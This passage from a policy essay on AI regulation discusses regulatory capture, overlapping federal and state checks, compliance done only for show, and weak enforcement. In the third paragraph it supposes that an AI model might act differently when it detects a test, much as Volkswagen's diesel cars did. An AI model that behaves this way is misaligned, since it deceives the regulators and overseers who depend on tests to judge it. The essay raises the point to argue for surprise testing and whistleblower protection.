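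The combination has to withstand regulatory capture, which happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The American aviation regulator, for example, let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI regulators will also depend heavily on developers' expertise. Bessent warns about a different kind of capture, in which large developers use rules to keep out competitors. Anthropic's proposals guard against this by covering only developers with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above $1 billion, but they do not prevent rules from being too easy for the largest companies to meet.

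Capturing one agency does less damage if victims can still sue and states can still pass stricter laws. A federal law that overrode the states and protected compliant companies from lawsuits would be much riskier, because it would leave that agency as the only check. Keeping several checks means developers may face conflicting rules. Trahan's revision would accept that drawback by leaving stricter state laws in force.

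Companies may also comply only for show. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run more cleanly when they recognised an emissions test. The cars passed for years, while some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. An AI model might behave differently when it detects a test, even if its developer never intended to cheat. Regulators therefore need surprise tests and evidence from real use. Auditors also need duties to somebody other than the company that pays them, as in Anthropic's 72-hour rule. Whistleblower protection helps because employees often know when a test means little. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes an earlier draft that would have required developers to follow their published safety plans, enforced by civil penalties and court orders.

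Weak enforcement is the most serious threat to the combination. On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and said it would not tolerate delay, but it specified no penalty, according to Eastland. A company cannot compare the cost of care with an unspecified penalty, and it may reasonably doubt a threat from an administration that opposes new rules. Private lawsuits can make up for some official inaction. Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer who has brought several cases against AI companies, told Axios that firms like his can act almost as "private attorneys general". Such firms can sue on behalf of the family of the man with chest pain, but they cannot sue over a pandemic that has not happened, because nobody has been injured yet. Preventing one therefore depends on officials who are willing to enforce the limit.
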